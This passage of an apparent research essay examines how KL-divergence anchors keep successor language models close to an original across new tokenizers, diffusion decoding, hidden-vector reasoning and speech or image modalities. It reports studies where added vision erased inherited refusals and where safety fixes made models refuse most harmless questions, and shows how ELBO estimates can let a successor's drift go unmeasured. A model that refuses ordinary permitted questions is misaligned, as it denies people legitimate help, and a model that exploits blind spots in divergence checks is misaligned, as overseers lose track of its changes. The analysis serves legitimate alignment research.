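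Such a failure would barely change the average divergence. If one training prompt in 1,000 is sensitive, and the copy differs from the original by 5 nats on those prompts and nowhere else, the average is 0.005 nats. Developers can give sensitive prompts more weight during the matching stages and compare refusal rates afterwards. The comparison needs many prompts. If the original complies with one harmful request in 1,000 and the copy with one in 100, a test of 100 requests would produce about one failure from the copy and usually none from the original, which is too few to tell the models apart.

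### Conversion or fresh pretraining

Conversion needs far less training than pretraining. Even Bolmo's 49 billion tokens are a small fraction of the trillions a new model needs. But a converted copy inherits the original's size and knowledge. Bolmo has only 4.5 percent more parameters than Olmo, and Chen and colleagues say that converted hybrids typically do worse than hybrids trained from scratch. A developer who builds a successor to gain new knowledge or a much larger network gets neither from conversion alone. The copy needs further training on new data. That training moves it away from the original again, but now from a known starting point and under a penalty that works as intended.

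If the gain from fresh pretraining is too large to give up, the developer can still convert a copy of the original to the new tokenizer and use it, frozen, as the reference. The copy gives probabilities over the new vocabulary, so the ordinary token-level penalty can be applied to a freshly pretrained successor without translating between vocabularies. The successor would still start far from the original. Training it to match the copy on every prompt would also teach it the original's mistakes, so the developer might limit the matching to prompts where dispositions matter more than skill. None of the studies above tested this arrangement. The reference would contain any errors introduced by the conversion, so there is reason to keep the unmodified original and occasionally check the successor's finished texts against it.

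## Architectures that do not give a probability for their text

A change of architecture rules out any anchor that compares the two models' weights. A weight-distance penalty adds up the squared differences between the weights of the model in training and those of the reference:

λ · Σ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Penalizing the squared distance between the new and original models' weights requires no text or probabilities, but every weight must have a counterpart in the other model. Many weights in a successor with different layers have none. Even when two networks have the same shape, the counterparts can be arbitrary. For example, swapping the two hidden units of a small network that computes 2 · max(0, x) + 5 · max(0, −x) gives a squared distance of 26 but doesn't change the function it computes.

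A KL penalty uses only output probabilities, so it still works when recurrent layers replace attention, as in the hybrids described above. It fails when a model can't assign a probability to a finished text, which is usually the case for diffusion language models. Models that reason in hidden vectors have a related problem, because part of their reasoning never becomes text.

### Filling in masked text

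A masked diffusion model starts from a response that is all blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, using the text on both sides, and the program keeps some of the predictions. After several steps no blanks remain. Generation can be fast because one step can fill many blanks. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that open models of this kind have grown from 8 billion to 100 billion parameters, and that the developers of the largest report that it is more than three times as fast as smaller conventional models. The text these models produce is still worse than that of the best conventional models.

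The probability of a finished text is hard to compute because the model could have filled the blanks in many orders. Suppose a model writes two-word answers, filling one blank at a time in random order. With both words blank, it gives "not" a probability of 0.5 in first place and "safe" a probability of 0.2 in second place. Once "not" is filled in, "safe" has a probability of 0.8, and once "safe" is filled in, "not" has a probability of 0.5. Filling from the left produces "not safe" with probability 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4, and filling from the right produces it with probability 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1. The probability of the text is the average, 0.25. A text of 20 tokens can be filled in more than two quintillion orders, which is too many to average directly.

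Developers use the evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. In the example, it is the average of ln 0.4 and ln 0.1, or −1.61, while the true log-probability is ln 0.25, or −1.39. The average of logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average, so the ELBO is never too high for a model that fills blanks in random order. A program can estimate it without listing the orders. It blanks out a random share t of the response y and checks how well the model restores the missing tokens:

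ELBO(y | x) = E [ (1/t) · Σ log p(yᵢ | the partly blanked y, x) ], summed over the blanks

The ELBO equals the log-probability if every order gives the text the same probability. According to *DiPOD* (2026), a perfectly trained diffusion model would meet this condition. Real models don't, which leaves a gap that *DiPOD* describes as non-negative but can't compute directly.

### Which way the error points

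The usual estimate of the reverse KL averages log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over the successor's responses. If the successor is a diffusion model and the reference is conventional, replacing the first term with the ELBO, a lower bound on log π(y | x), makes the estimate too low by the average gap between the two. The successor can then exceed a KL limit while the estimate remains within it.

If the reference is the diffusion model and the successor is conventional, the ELBO replaces the second term, the reference's log-probability. The ELBO is a lower bound and this term is subtracted, so the KL estimate is too high and the anchor is stricter than intended. The forward KL swaps the two models, so its estimate is too low when the reference is the diffusion model and too high when the successor is.

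| Successor | Reference | Reverse KL estimate | Forward KL estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Conventional | Too low | Too high |
| Conventional | Diffusion | Too high | Too low |
| Diffusion | Diffusion | Either | Either |

A developer with a diffusion successor could therefore limit the forward KL and get a cautious estimate. But the forward KL increases only slightly when the successor adds behaviour. Suppose the original gives a harmful response once in a million times, and the successor gives it 10 percent of the time but is otherwise unchanged. The reverse KL is about 1.06 nats, while the forward KL is only about 0.11 nats.

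When two diffusion models are compared, the gaps between their ELBOs and their true log-likelihoods partly cancel, but this is hard to rely on. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) warns that the gap depends on how a model is built, which makes ELBO comparisons between different designs unreliable. *Stop Training for the Worst* (2026) replaces random blanks in training with ones closer to those the model meets in generation, which raises the question of whether the ELBO is still a reliable bound for the resulting model.

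Training against the estimate could also make the error grow. The estimated reverse KL falls whenever the ELBO of the successor's own responses falls, which can happen because the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability widens, even if the responses stay just as likely. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for badly graded responses, where pushing down the ELBO does not guarantee that the response becomes less likely. The paper instead pushes down an upper bound on the log-probability, which raised accuracy on Sudoku puzzles by 27 points over earlier methods. This bound contains a constant that doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it doesn't affect the gradient and training can ignore it, but a numerical limit on divergence would need its value.

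### Exact scores when the order is fixed

Large diffusion models usually fill their blanks by a fixed rule, such as choosing the blank where the model is most confident, rather than in random order. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a rule makes the exact probability of a text computable, because only one order of filling in that text is consistent with the rule. The program starts with all blanks, uses the rule to find the next position, records the probability of the true token there, fills in that token and repeats. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-probability of the text.

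In the example, the ELBO implies a probability of 0.2 for "not safe". A rule that fills the left blank first gives it 0.4, and a rule that fills the right blank first gives it 0.1. So for a model that follows a rule, the ELBO of a particular text can be too high as well as too low.

The probabilities that the ELBO implies add up to at most one over all texts. No such set of probabilities can give a higher average log-probability on a model's own responses than the model's true probabilities do. The "too low" entries in the table above, which are the dangerous errors, are averages over the diffusion model's own responses, so they hold for any way of filling the blanks. The "too high" entries, which are the cautious errors, are not guaranteed to hold once the model follows a rule.

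Turok and colleagues measured both scores for LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, on three collections of human-written text. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.29 by the ELBO and 14.50 by the exact method, and the other two collections showed similar differences. The gaps are 0.05 to 0.08 nats per token, or 11 to 16 nats over a 200-token response. If the gap is similar on text the model writes itself, it alone would exceed the 10-nat limit discussed in the last section.

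The exact method takes as many runs of the model as generating the text did, so it needs more computation than the ELBO for long responses. It gives the probability that a penalty on finished responses requires, and the tokenizers don't have to match. Turok and colleagues used it only to evaluate models, not to anchor them. It doesn't work if the program chooses which blanks to fill at random or can revise tokens it has already written. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) describes a large model that edits its own tokens. *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) derives a bound over the whole sequence of edits for models that revise their text, but like the ELBO, it is a lower bound. A developer who wants a reliable anchor therefore has a reason to fill blanks in an order set by a fixed rule and not allow revisions, at least for the responses used to measure divergence.

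If both models are diffusion models with the same tokenizer, another option is to compare the whole sequence of steps that produces a text. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025) proves that the divergence between these sequences is at least as large as the divergence between the finished texts, so limiting the first also limits the second. *FAIR-Calib* (2026) splits the divergence between the sequences into one term per step. This doesn't help if the original is a conventional model that writes only from left to right. A successor that fills blanks in any other order would take steps that have zero probability under the original, so the divergence would be infinite.

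### How training programs estimate the ratio

The first reinforcement learning methods for diffusion models used a rougher estimate than the ELBO. *d1* (Zhao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) blanks out the entire response, runs the model once and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. It uses this estimate both to weight the updates and to compute the KL penalty. The estimate treats the tokens as independent of each other, so in the example it would give "not safe" a probability of 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1. Zhao and colleagues chose this estimate for speed, because LLaDA's own estimate of the ELBO requires running the model on 128 partly blanked copies of each response.

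Training with this estimate improved benchmark scores, and the GSM8K score rose from 76.7 to 81.1 percent when it was combined with training on worked solutions. Later work found better estimates. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions on Sudoku. Both versions with the one-run estimate failed to learn properly. The version that split the ELBO into a separate score for each token collapsed, and only the version that used the ELBO of the whole response trained stably. That version raised LLaDA's average Sudoku score from 15.7 to 86.0 percent, compared with 22.2 percent for the method of Zhao and colleagues.

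Ou and colleagues also tested three forms of the KL penalty in the training objective. Training fluctuated and then collapsed with the plain difference between the two ELBOs. The reward stayed low with Schulman's variant, which contains an exponential. Training was stable with half the squared difference. The collapse is consistent with what Shah and colleagues found when they differentiated the log-ratio in conventional models. The gradient of half the squared difference is the difference multiplied by the gradient of the successor's score, which gives the same update as subtracting the log-ratio from the reward. The squared form is therefore a sensible penalty, but its value is not the KL divergence and shouldn't be reported as one.

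The best measurements of noise are in *LLaDA 1.5*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025). They trained LLaDA with DPO on 350,000 preference pairs and replaced each log-probability in the loss with an estimated ELBO, so each pair requires four estimates. The table gives the variance of the resulting score.

| Blanked copies per response | Same blanks for both models | Variance of the score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
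| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 |
| 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 |
| 8 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 |
| 4 | No | 2183.7 | 82.0 |

Using the same blanks for the model being trained and the reference model cut the variance by a factor of about 1,000. Some sets of blanks are harder to fill than others, and using the same set for both models cancels most of the difference in difficulty. Zhu and colleagues point out that the same method applies to a KL penalty.

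A conventional reference model doesn't use blanks, so the two models can't share them to cancel noise. The reference's score is exact, but all the noise in the successor's score remains. If each model contributes half of the variance of 2183.7, reducing it to 2.2 would take roughly 2,000 blanked copies of each response instead of four. Spacing the fractions of text blanked more evenly would help somewhat. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) traces much of the noise to drawing that fraction at random and uses fixed values instead. Where a fixed filling rule is available, the exact method avoids this noise.

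This noise hardly affects benchmark scores. The GSM8K score fell by less than a point without shared blanks. Zhu and colleagues also consider the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability negligible in a well-trained model. Ignoring the gap may do little harm in DPO, because the loss compares two responses and much of the gap cancels. But a limit on divergence involves no such comparison, so the gap remains, and the gaps Turok and colleagues measured are too large to ignore in that case.

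The ELBO is still the standard substitute in larger models. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes training a 100-billion-parameter model on preferences against a frozen reference, using ELBO differences in place of log-ratios. *LLaDA2.1* reports large-scale reinforcement learning that also uses the ELBO as a substitute.

Tang and colleagues try to avoid scoring whole texts. They blank out part of a response and give the same partial text to the model in training, its recent version and the frozen reference. The training target is a weighted geometric mean of the recent version's and the reference's predictions for the blanks, shifted upwards if the response was graded well. Accuracy on planning tasks was up to 19.6 points higher than with the best ELBO-based methods for one model, and 0.6 to 5 points higher across several tasks for another. The frozen reference is a real anchor in this method, and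 the gap in the ELBO doesn't enter the loss. But the reference must be able to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, which a conventional original can't do. A developer could convert a copy of the original into a diffusion model and use that as the reference, with the risks described in the last section.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a model that can reason without writing. After each step, a language model normally turns its last internal vector into a token and uses that token as its next input. Coconut uses the vector itself instead. One vector can hold several possible next steps at once, and Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that require searching among alternatives.

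CODI (2025) trains a model to do this by distillation. The student learns to give the right answer and to match, at chosen steps, the internal vectors of a teacher that reasons in words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines both methods on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so the published evidence here comes from small models.

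The KL penalty doesn't fail in the same way as it does for diffusion models. If the number of hidden steps is fixed, the vectors follow from the prompt without any random draw. The program can compute them and then multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens as usual. The trouble is that the penalty covers only the answer. With z for the written reasoning and a for the answer, the chain rule gives

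KL(reasoning and answer) = KL(answer) + E[KL(reasoning, given the answer)]

The last term is never negative, so a limit on answers alone is always weaker than or equal to a limit on both.

Suppose a bank's assistant can reject a loan application because of either the applicant's income or the applicant's neighbourhood. The original relies on the neighbourhood 1 percent of the time and the successor 50 percent of the time, but both always reject this application. The divergence between their answers is zero, while the divergence between their reasoning and answers together is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6 nats. If the successor reasons in vectors, the developer can't measure this second divergence and would learn of the change only from other applications, in which income and neighbourhood lead to different decisions.

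Penalizing the distance between hidden vectors, as CODI does, could partly constrain the unwritten steps. But someone must choose which vectors should match, and the distance does not measure differences in probability. CODI is a distillation method, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* uses it to study reasoning, not to preserve a model's dispositions.

Comparing answers takes some work if the original reasons in words before answering, because its probability for an answer is a sum over all the reasoning it might have written first. The developer can estimate this probability by sampling several reasoning texts from the original for each prompt, computing the answer's probability after each one and taking the average. The same reasoning texts can be reused for all of the successor's answers to that prompt. The logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average, so this method tends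 to overstate the divergence, which errs on the side of caution.

In the opposite case, the original never wrote reasoning but the successor does. A penalty on the whole response would then fall mostly on the reasoning, because such text is unlikely under the original. If the reasoning is 500 tokens long and the two models differ by 1 nat per token, it adds 500 nats before the answer begins.

If the penalty leaves out the reasoning, the original can score the answer given either the prompt alone or the prompt and the successor's reasoning. Using the prompt alone makes the penalty too strict. Suppose both models answer yes half the time, but the successor's reasoning always determines its answer. The two answer distributions are the same, so the divergence is zero, yet each response receives a log-ratio of ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats. Such a penalty would discourage reasoning that affects the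 answer. Including the successor's reasoning removes this problem, but the anchor then doesn't constrain the reasoning at all. Reasoning that led the original to a harmful answer would carry no penalty.

The fairest comparison is between the overall distributions of answers. To estimate the successor's distribution, the developer samples several reasoning texts per prompt and averages the answer's probability over them. Here the noisy average is for the successor, so the estimate is too low, as it is with the ELBO.

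### Comparing samples alone

If a model gives no usable probabilities at all, a developer can still generate responses from both models and compare them. *Model Equality Testing* is a method of this kind, designed to check whether a company that sells access to a model is really serving the one it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is based on a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two texts are. With y and y′ drawn from one model and z and z′ from the other,

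MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(y, z)]

If responses from the same model resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's responses, the result is positive.

The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. The strictest kernel is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to a model's choices among a fixed list of tools and notes that it detects any difference, given enough samples. For the two-letter models P and Q from earlier, it gives an MMD² of 0.06. Long responses are almost never identical, so this kernel would be 0 for almost every pair. *Model Equality Testing* therefore uses kernels that also count partial matches. According to *DiFR* (2025), one of them counts the positions at which two texts have the same character or token.

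A kernel that gives partial credit for similar texts can fail to distinguish two different models. Suppose one model writes only "aa" and "bb", another writes only "ab" and "ba", and each model produces its two texts equally often. The models never produce the same text, but each letter is equally common in each position. A kernel that counts matching positions therefore gives an MMD of exactly zero, and collecting more samples does not reveal the difference.

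The number of samples needed depends on the difference to be detected. With the usual standards (a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference), telling a refusal rate of 50 percent from one of 55 percent takes about 1,600 responses from each model, even if a program sorts refusals from other responses perfectly. It takes about 3,000 responses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one example of a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses.

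MMD also lacks the KL divergence's heavy penalty for text that the original would almost never write. If the successor gives a forbidden answer once in 1,000 times and is otherwise unchanged, MMD² can't exceed two millionths for a kernel between 0 and 1. Whether the original gave that answer once in 10,000 times or never makes almost no difference to MMD². A successor is supposed to differ from its original in some ways, so a test of whether the two are equal will always reject equality with enough samples. The size of the MMD is more informative, particularly when compared with the MMD for a change the developer considers acceptable.

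MAUVE, another measure based on samples, uses a language model to turn each text into a vector, groups similar vectors into clusters and compares how often each model's texts fall into each cluster. With 100 clusters, 1,000 texts from each model average ten per cluster, so a stable result takes thousands of texts. Turok and colleagues compared MAUVE with a language model that judged which of two ways of filling blanks produced better text. The two agreed in 12 of the 14 cases where the judge had a clear preference. This is fair evidence that MAUVE detects differences in quality, but texts with opposite meanings, such as "take this with alcohol" and "don't take this with alcohol", may well fall into the same cluster.

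If only the successor lacks probabilities, the original can still score the samples. *DiFR* describes a test that draws one response per prompt from the model being tested and typically 100 from a reference model, here the original. The test uses the reference's probabilities to score how predictable each response is, then ranks the single response among the 100. If the two models behave alike, every rank is equally common over many prompts. A collapsed, repetitive successor would rank near the predictable end almost every time, so the test would expose it even if it looked close to the original when judged only by how well the original predicted its text. The test would miss a successor that replaced some of the original's answers with others that are equally predictable under the original's probabilities.

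## New inputs and outputs that the original never had

If a successor takes a photograph as input but answers in text, a text-only original can still score the answer when given a written substitute for the photograph. If the successor outputs a picture, speech or a robot arm movement, the original can't score that output, even with a written substitute for the prompt.

### Giving the original a transcript

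For new inputs, the developer can translate. A speech recognizer turns a recording into a transcript, or a captioning model describes a picture, and the original receives this text in place of the raw input. Write v for the raw input and c for its transcript or caption. The penalty is then the average, over prompts and inputs, of

KL(π(· | x, v) ‖ π₀(· | x, c))

A caption rarely contains everything in a picture. Suppose a user asks what colour a car is. Half the pictures show a red car and half a blue one, but the caption is always "a car outside a house". The successor sees the picture and answers correctly, while the original, which has only the caption, answers "red" and "blue" equally often. Every correct answer then has a log-ratio of ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats, only because the successor can see the picture.

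No successor that answers correctly can avoid this cost. Let π̄(y | x, c) be the successor's average distribution of answers over all inputs that share a caption. The log-ratio splits into two parts:

log [π(y | x, v) / π₀(y | x, c)] = log [π(y | x, v) / π̄(y | x, c)] + log [π̄(y | x, c) / π₀(y | x, c)]

The average of the term with π and π̄ is the conditional mutual information I(y; v | x, c), which measures how much the answer reveals about the input beyond what the caption already gives. The average of the other term is a KL divergence. So

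average penalty = I(y; v | x, c) + KL(π̄ ‖ π₀)

Neither part can be negative, so the penalty is never less than the mutual information. In the example, the successor also outputs "red" and "blue" equally often on average, so the mutual information accounts for all 0.69 nats. If the original instead output "red" 30 percent of the time, "blue" 20 percent and "I can't tell" 50 percent, the penalty would be 1.4 nats, and the mutual information would account for about half of it. The forward KL would be infinite for a successor that is certain, because the successor gives no probability to "blue" in cases where the original still does.

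Without a reward, the best anchored successor would ignore the picture and guess like the original. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and β = 0.1, it would name the right colour almost every time, as in the yes-or-no example at the start, because the reward outweighs the penalty for diverging on a single detail. But a description with twenty independent details of this kind diverges from the original by 13.9 nats, about as much as always giving a response that the original would give once in a million times, so a limit on divergence can't distinguish a good description from such a response.

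The penalty also doesn't distinguish proper uses of what the successor hears from improper ones. Suppose the original gives detailed investment advice to half the people who ask for it. A successor that used the voice to give the advice to every man and no woman would also incur a penalty of 0.69 nats, which is desirable in this case. A developer could remove the floor by having a speech synthesizer read each transcript in many voices and comparing only the successor's average answer with the original's, but that average would completely hide the discrimination.

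It is better to choose what goes into the transcript. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes a speech model that receives the transcript and features of the speaker's prosody (rhythm and intonation). Similarly, a developer who wants the new model to respond to a caller's distress but not to the caller's sex could add a note about emotion to the transcript given to the original model and not mention the caller's sex.

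### A teacher that cannot hear

In *Batched Speech Decisions Without Decoding*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) connected a frozen speech encoder to the frozen text model Qwen3-32B through a small trainable network. They used distillation to train this network so that the model would respond to a recording as it would to the correct transcript.

After 6,000 more training steps on recordings of men and women, the model still identified the speaker's gender correctly only 53 percent of the time. The encoder's output contained the information, since a simple classifier could predict gender from it with 97.5 percent accuracy. The training loss kept falling because the model was getting better at imitating a teacher that had no information about the speaker's gender. When Jin and colleagues trained on the correct answers instead, with the same recordings and schedule, accuracy rose to 88 or 89 percent,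 depending on the network's design.

They then distilled ordinary content from the transcript and used labelled answers only for questions about gender and emotion. Accuracy reached 90 percent on both. An anchor could plausibly work the same way, with the developer lifting the penalty for questions about the voice and keeping it for everything else. The exemption may have side effects, since the mixed training lowered the model's score by 16 points on one set of 100 spoken questions, though by only 1 point on another set. Almost all of the 16-point loss came on recordings of real people.

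### Distilling a text model into its speech version

Held, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced DiVA, an early speech model distilled from a text model, in *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*. They froze Llama 3 and trained an audio front end on 3,500 hours of English recordings with transcripts. The main loss measured the difference between two versions of the model's last internal vector before the first word of its answer, one produced from the recording and the other from the transcript. Equal vectors give equal next-token probabilities, and comparing vectors takes less computation than a KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. Users preferred DiVA to Qwen 2 Audio in 72 percent of 522 comparisons, although DiVA used less than a hundredth of the training compute.

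DiVA also copied Llama 3's faults. Llama 3 classifies almost any text as humorous or sarcastic, and DiVA answered "yes" more than 90 percent of the time when asked about either quality. Both models tended to write Chinese and Japanese translations in the Latin alphabet. These shared faults are good evidence that dispositions can pass from written to spoken input, which an anchor requires.

*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) reports separate measurements of forgetting and misalignment in speech models adapted from text models. Forgetting is the KL divergence between the original and the speech model when both read text. Misalignment is the divergence between the speech model's predictions from text and its predictions from equivalent speech. Forgetting is easier to use for an anchor, because the original can read the prompt and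 the caption floor doesn't arise.

Versions of Qwen2.5-3B were trained with and without the original as teacher. On audiobooks and conversational recordings, misalignment grew with more training when there was no teacher. With distillation alone, it fell towards a fitted limit of 0.13. That limit dropped to 0.04 with synthetic speech on a much wider range of subjects, so most of the 0.13 is probably due to subjects missing from the recordings rather than to information that the transcripts omit.

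The final method, SALAD, distils on natural speech and then adds a little synthetic speech on the subjects where the speech model and its text original differ most. The table shows how many points each speech model loses on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with its text original reading the same questions.

| Speech model | Loss with spoken questions | Loss with written questions |
|---|---|---|
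| DiVA (8B) | 26.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| SALAD-3B | 4.6 | −0.5 |
| SALAD-7B | 6.2 | −0.9 |

Transcribing the questions and passing them to Qwen2.5-7B lowered the score by only 2.2 points. The SALAD models answered written questions slightly better than their originals, which is harmless but still a departure from the originals' behavior.

The method closest to an ordinary KL penalty is X-OPD. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *X-OPD*, let the speech model Qwen3-Omni write its own answers, and its text counterpart scored every token of them. The training signal for token t, with S for the spoken prompt and T for its text, is

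log π₀(yₜ | T, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | S, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

A corresponding signal, with T in both places, covers written prompts. Before this training, Qwen3-Omni scored on average 11.3 percent lower than its text counterpart when given speech and 5.5 percent lower when given text. Afterwards, the differences were 3.4 and 1.0 percent. Distilling from fixed answers or with the forward KL made the model worse than it was before training. The spoken prompts were synthetic readings of written text, so the transcript lost almost nothing that mattered, and the floor was close to zero.

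In one version, Cao and colleagues trained only on written prompts, and the difference with speech still fell from 11.3 to 6.9 percent. So keeping a successor close to the original on text, where the penalty is exact, may also give some protection on speech, at least for knowledge and reasoning.

### What happens to refusals

Refusals of harmful requests seem to carry over less well. In the most informative experiment, Lee, Kim and colleagues added vision to Llama-2-Chat 7B (*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, 2024). They first removed all the unsafe text and images their filters could find in the training data, so that unsafe examples would not explain the result. They did the same with Tulu-2 7B, which has the same architecture but was trained without reinforcement learning, and then tried several repairs. The figures are percentages.

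| Model | Harmful answers, text only | Harmful answers, with images | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat before vision | 10.4 | – | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat with vision | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| + safety examples mixed into vision training | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| + safety examples after vision training | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |
| Tulu-2 with vision | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 |
| + DPO on text preferences | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 |
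| + DPO on preferences with images | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 |

Llama's other text abilities barely changed, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the loss. The increase from 10.4 to 54.4 percent happened on prompts the original could read. A KL penalty on those prompts would at least have detected the change, though the study didn't train with one. Adding safety examples afterwards restored the refusals but also made the model refuse most harmless questions. Lee and colleagues recommend averaging the weights of a safety-trained model and one with strong vision.

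The Tulu-2 results suggest that anchoring on text alone is risky. Training on text preferences cut harmful answers to text by about 24 points but harmful answers to images by less than 5. The gap between text and images is more useful than the rates themselves, which are weak evidence about current systems because both models in this study are old and small.

Lee and colleagues took their safety examples from Zong and colleagues. According to *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), Zong and colleagues had already found that visual training weakens inherited safety and that a small set of such examples can restore it. *Compositional Unalignment* also lists a repair that needs no training, in which the model describes the image in text before it answers. This fits well with a caption-based anchor because the original can read the same description. If the successor answers from the description alone,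 the floor disappears, but the successor also loses any advantage of seeing the picture.

Evidence on speech is less alarming but also less controlled. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, had a synthetic voice read 588 harmful requests to several speech models. Five refused 60 to 100 percent of the requests, and a sixth, LLaMA-Omni, refused almost none. In those five, the tendency to refuse depended mainly on the inherited text model and hardly at all on the tested components that connect audio to it, which is a reason to expect refusals to survive if training leaves the text model largely intact. But the study doesn't report how often the original text models refused the same requests, so it can't show how much of that tendency was lost. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) gave models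 the same prompts as text and as audio and found only modest differences in how toxic the answers were. Phi-4's answers were more toxic with audio, and Qwen2's with text.

The caption floor can even be useful for refusals. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) describes a test that gives ten models the same harmful requests in writing and in six tones of voice. The transcript is the same for all six tones, so an original that reads it has a single refusal rate. A successor that complied with a request in a sad voice but refused it in an angry one would be penalized for the difference.

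### Outputs that the original cannot score

Suppose a reply consists of a text t and a sound a. The chain rule splits the divergence into a part for the text and a remainder:

KL(text and sound) = KL(text) + E[KL(sound, given the text)]

The original model can assign probabilities to the successor's text but not to its sound. If every sound is given zero probability under the original, any chance of producing sound makes the divergence infinite, so the best anchored model produces only text. Replacing the zero with a small probability makes the result depend on the value chosen. If the successor gives each of 100 sound tokens a probability of 1, they add about 1,380 nats to the divergence when the original's probability is set to one in a million per token, and about 690 when it is set to one in a thousand, and either amount would be far larger than the contribution from the text.

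In *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation*, Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026) studied models that alternate between writing a few words of text and producing the matching sound tokens. Step-Audio-2-mini answered 75.3 percent of spoken mathematics questions correctly when it produced only text. When it also produced speech, its text was correct for only 32.5 percent of the same questions. So a developer can't assume that adding speech output leaves a model's text unchanged.

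The remedy uses separate targets for text and sound. At each text position, the target comes from the frozen starting model in text-only mode, given only the words so far. At sound positions, it comes from the same frozen model in speech mode. Accuracy of the text in speech mode rose to 58.9 percent, while the text-only score hardly changed.

| Training on Step-Audio-2-mini | Text written while speaking | Spoken answer |
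|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 28.7 |
| Separate targets for text and sound | 58.9 | 36.2 |
| No target for sound | 60.0 | 29.7 |
| Text teacher scores the full vocabulary | 60.7 | 11.2 |

The last row is probably an example of the zero-probability problem. A model in text-only mode gives sound tokens almost no probability, so a student that copies its whole distribution learns to avoid them. Restricting the comparison to text tokens prevented this, but the text loss then no longer controls when the model speaks. These are distillation results, and the reference for sound was an existing speech model. A text-only original can't fill that role, so the developer would need a later reference for sound, such as the first version that could speak, and the sound would be only as trustworthy as that version.

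The text part of the penalty also has a floor. The successor's prediction of each word depends on the sounds it has already produced as well as the earlier words, while the original's depends only on the earlier words. By the same argument as for captions, the sum over text positions exceeds the true text divergence by the information that the words carry about those sounds, which makes the penalty stricter than intended.

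Some speech models produce no text for the original text model to score. Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) solved this in *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* with a model that listens without transcribing, then writes each word of its continuation before speaking it. The frozen original receives the true transcript and supplies next-token targets for the written words, with forward KL as the loss. A separate loss trains the speech. Distillation, combined with some training on plain text, improved factual answers in both text and speech. Developers who want to keep using the original as an anchor have a strong reason to choose such a design, because it gives the original text to score for every spoken word.

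But the listener never sees the draft. In the table above, the text was right 58.9 percent of the time and the speech only 36.2 percent. An anchor on the draft would have missed most of that difference. It would also miss everything a voice or a picture adds to the words. The text part of the divergence would be zero whether a successor said "take your time" in a kind or a threatening tone, and whether it attached a harmless or a forbidden picture to "Here is the image you asked for".

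Transcribing or captioning the finished output and giving the text to the original model would catch some of this. The comparison is lenient, because turning sound into text can only reduce a divergence. The developer also lacks the successor's probability for the transcript, which is a sum over every recording that would produce those words, and so has to compare samples instead.

### Tool calls and physical actions

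Many models act by writing a tool call, a line of structured text that another program carries out, such as an instruction to delete a file. The original model gives this text a nonzero probability, so the penalty is finite. But if the format was rare in the original's training data, much of the penalty comes from punctuation and field names.

Suppose a user asks the model to tidy up a folder. The original, asked in plain words, would archive old files 90 percent of the time and delete them 10 percent. The successor does the reverse. The divergence between these choices is 0.8 · ln 9, or about 1.8 nats. If the tool call is 30 tokens long, an unfamiliar format that adds 1 nat per token adds 30 nats in total. The anchor then mostly discourages tool calls, whatever they do, and the change from archiving to deleting is hard to see in the total divergence.

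The developer can put the tool's documentation and a few examples in the original's prompt, which should raise the probability that the original gives to calls in the new format. Alternatively, a program can rewrite each call as a plain sentence, such as "delete the old files", and the developer can compare the two models' choices among these sentences. This applies the caption method to outputs, and it ignores any detail that the sentence leaves out, such as which folder the files are in. The text that a tool sends back needs no penalty because it comes from the tool rather than either model, so its probability is the same on both sides and cancels. If the tool returns a screenshot, the original needs a caption again.

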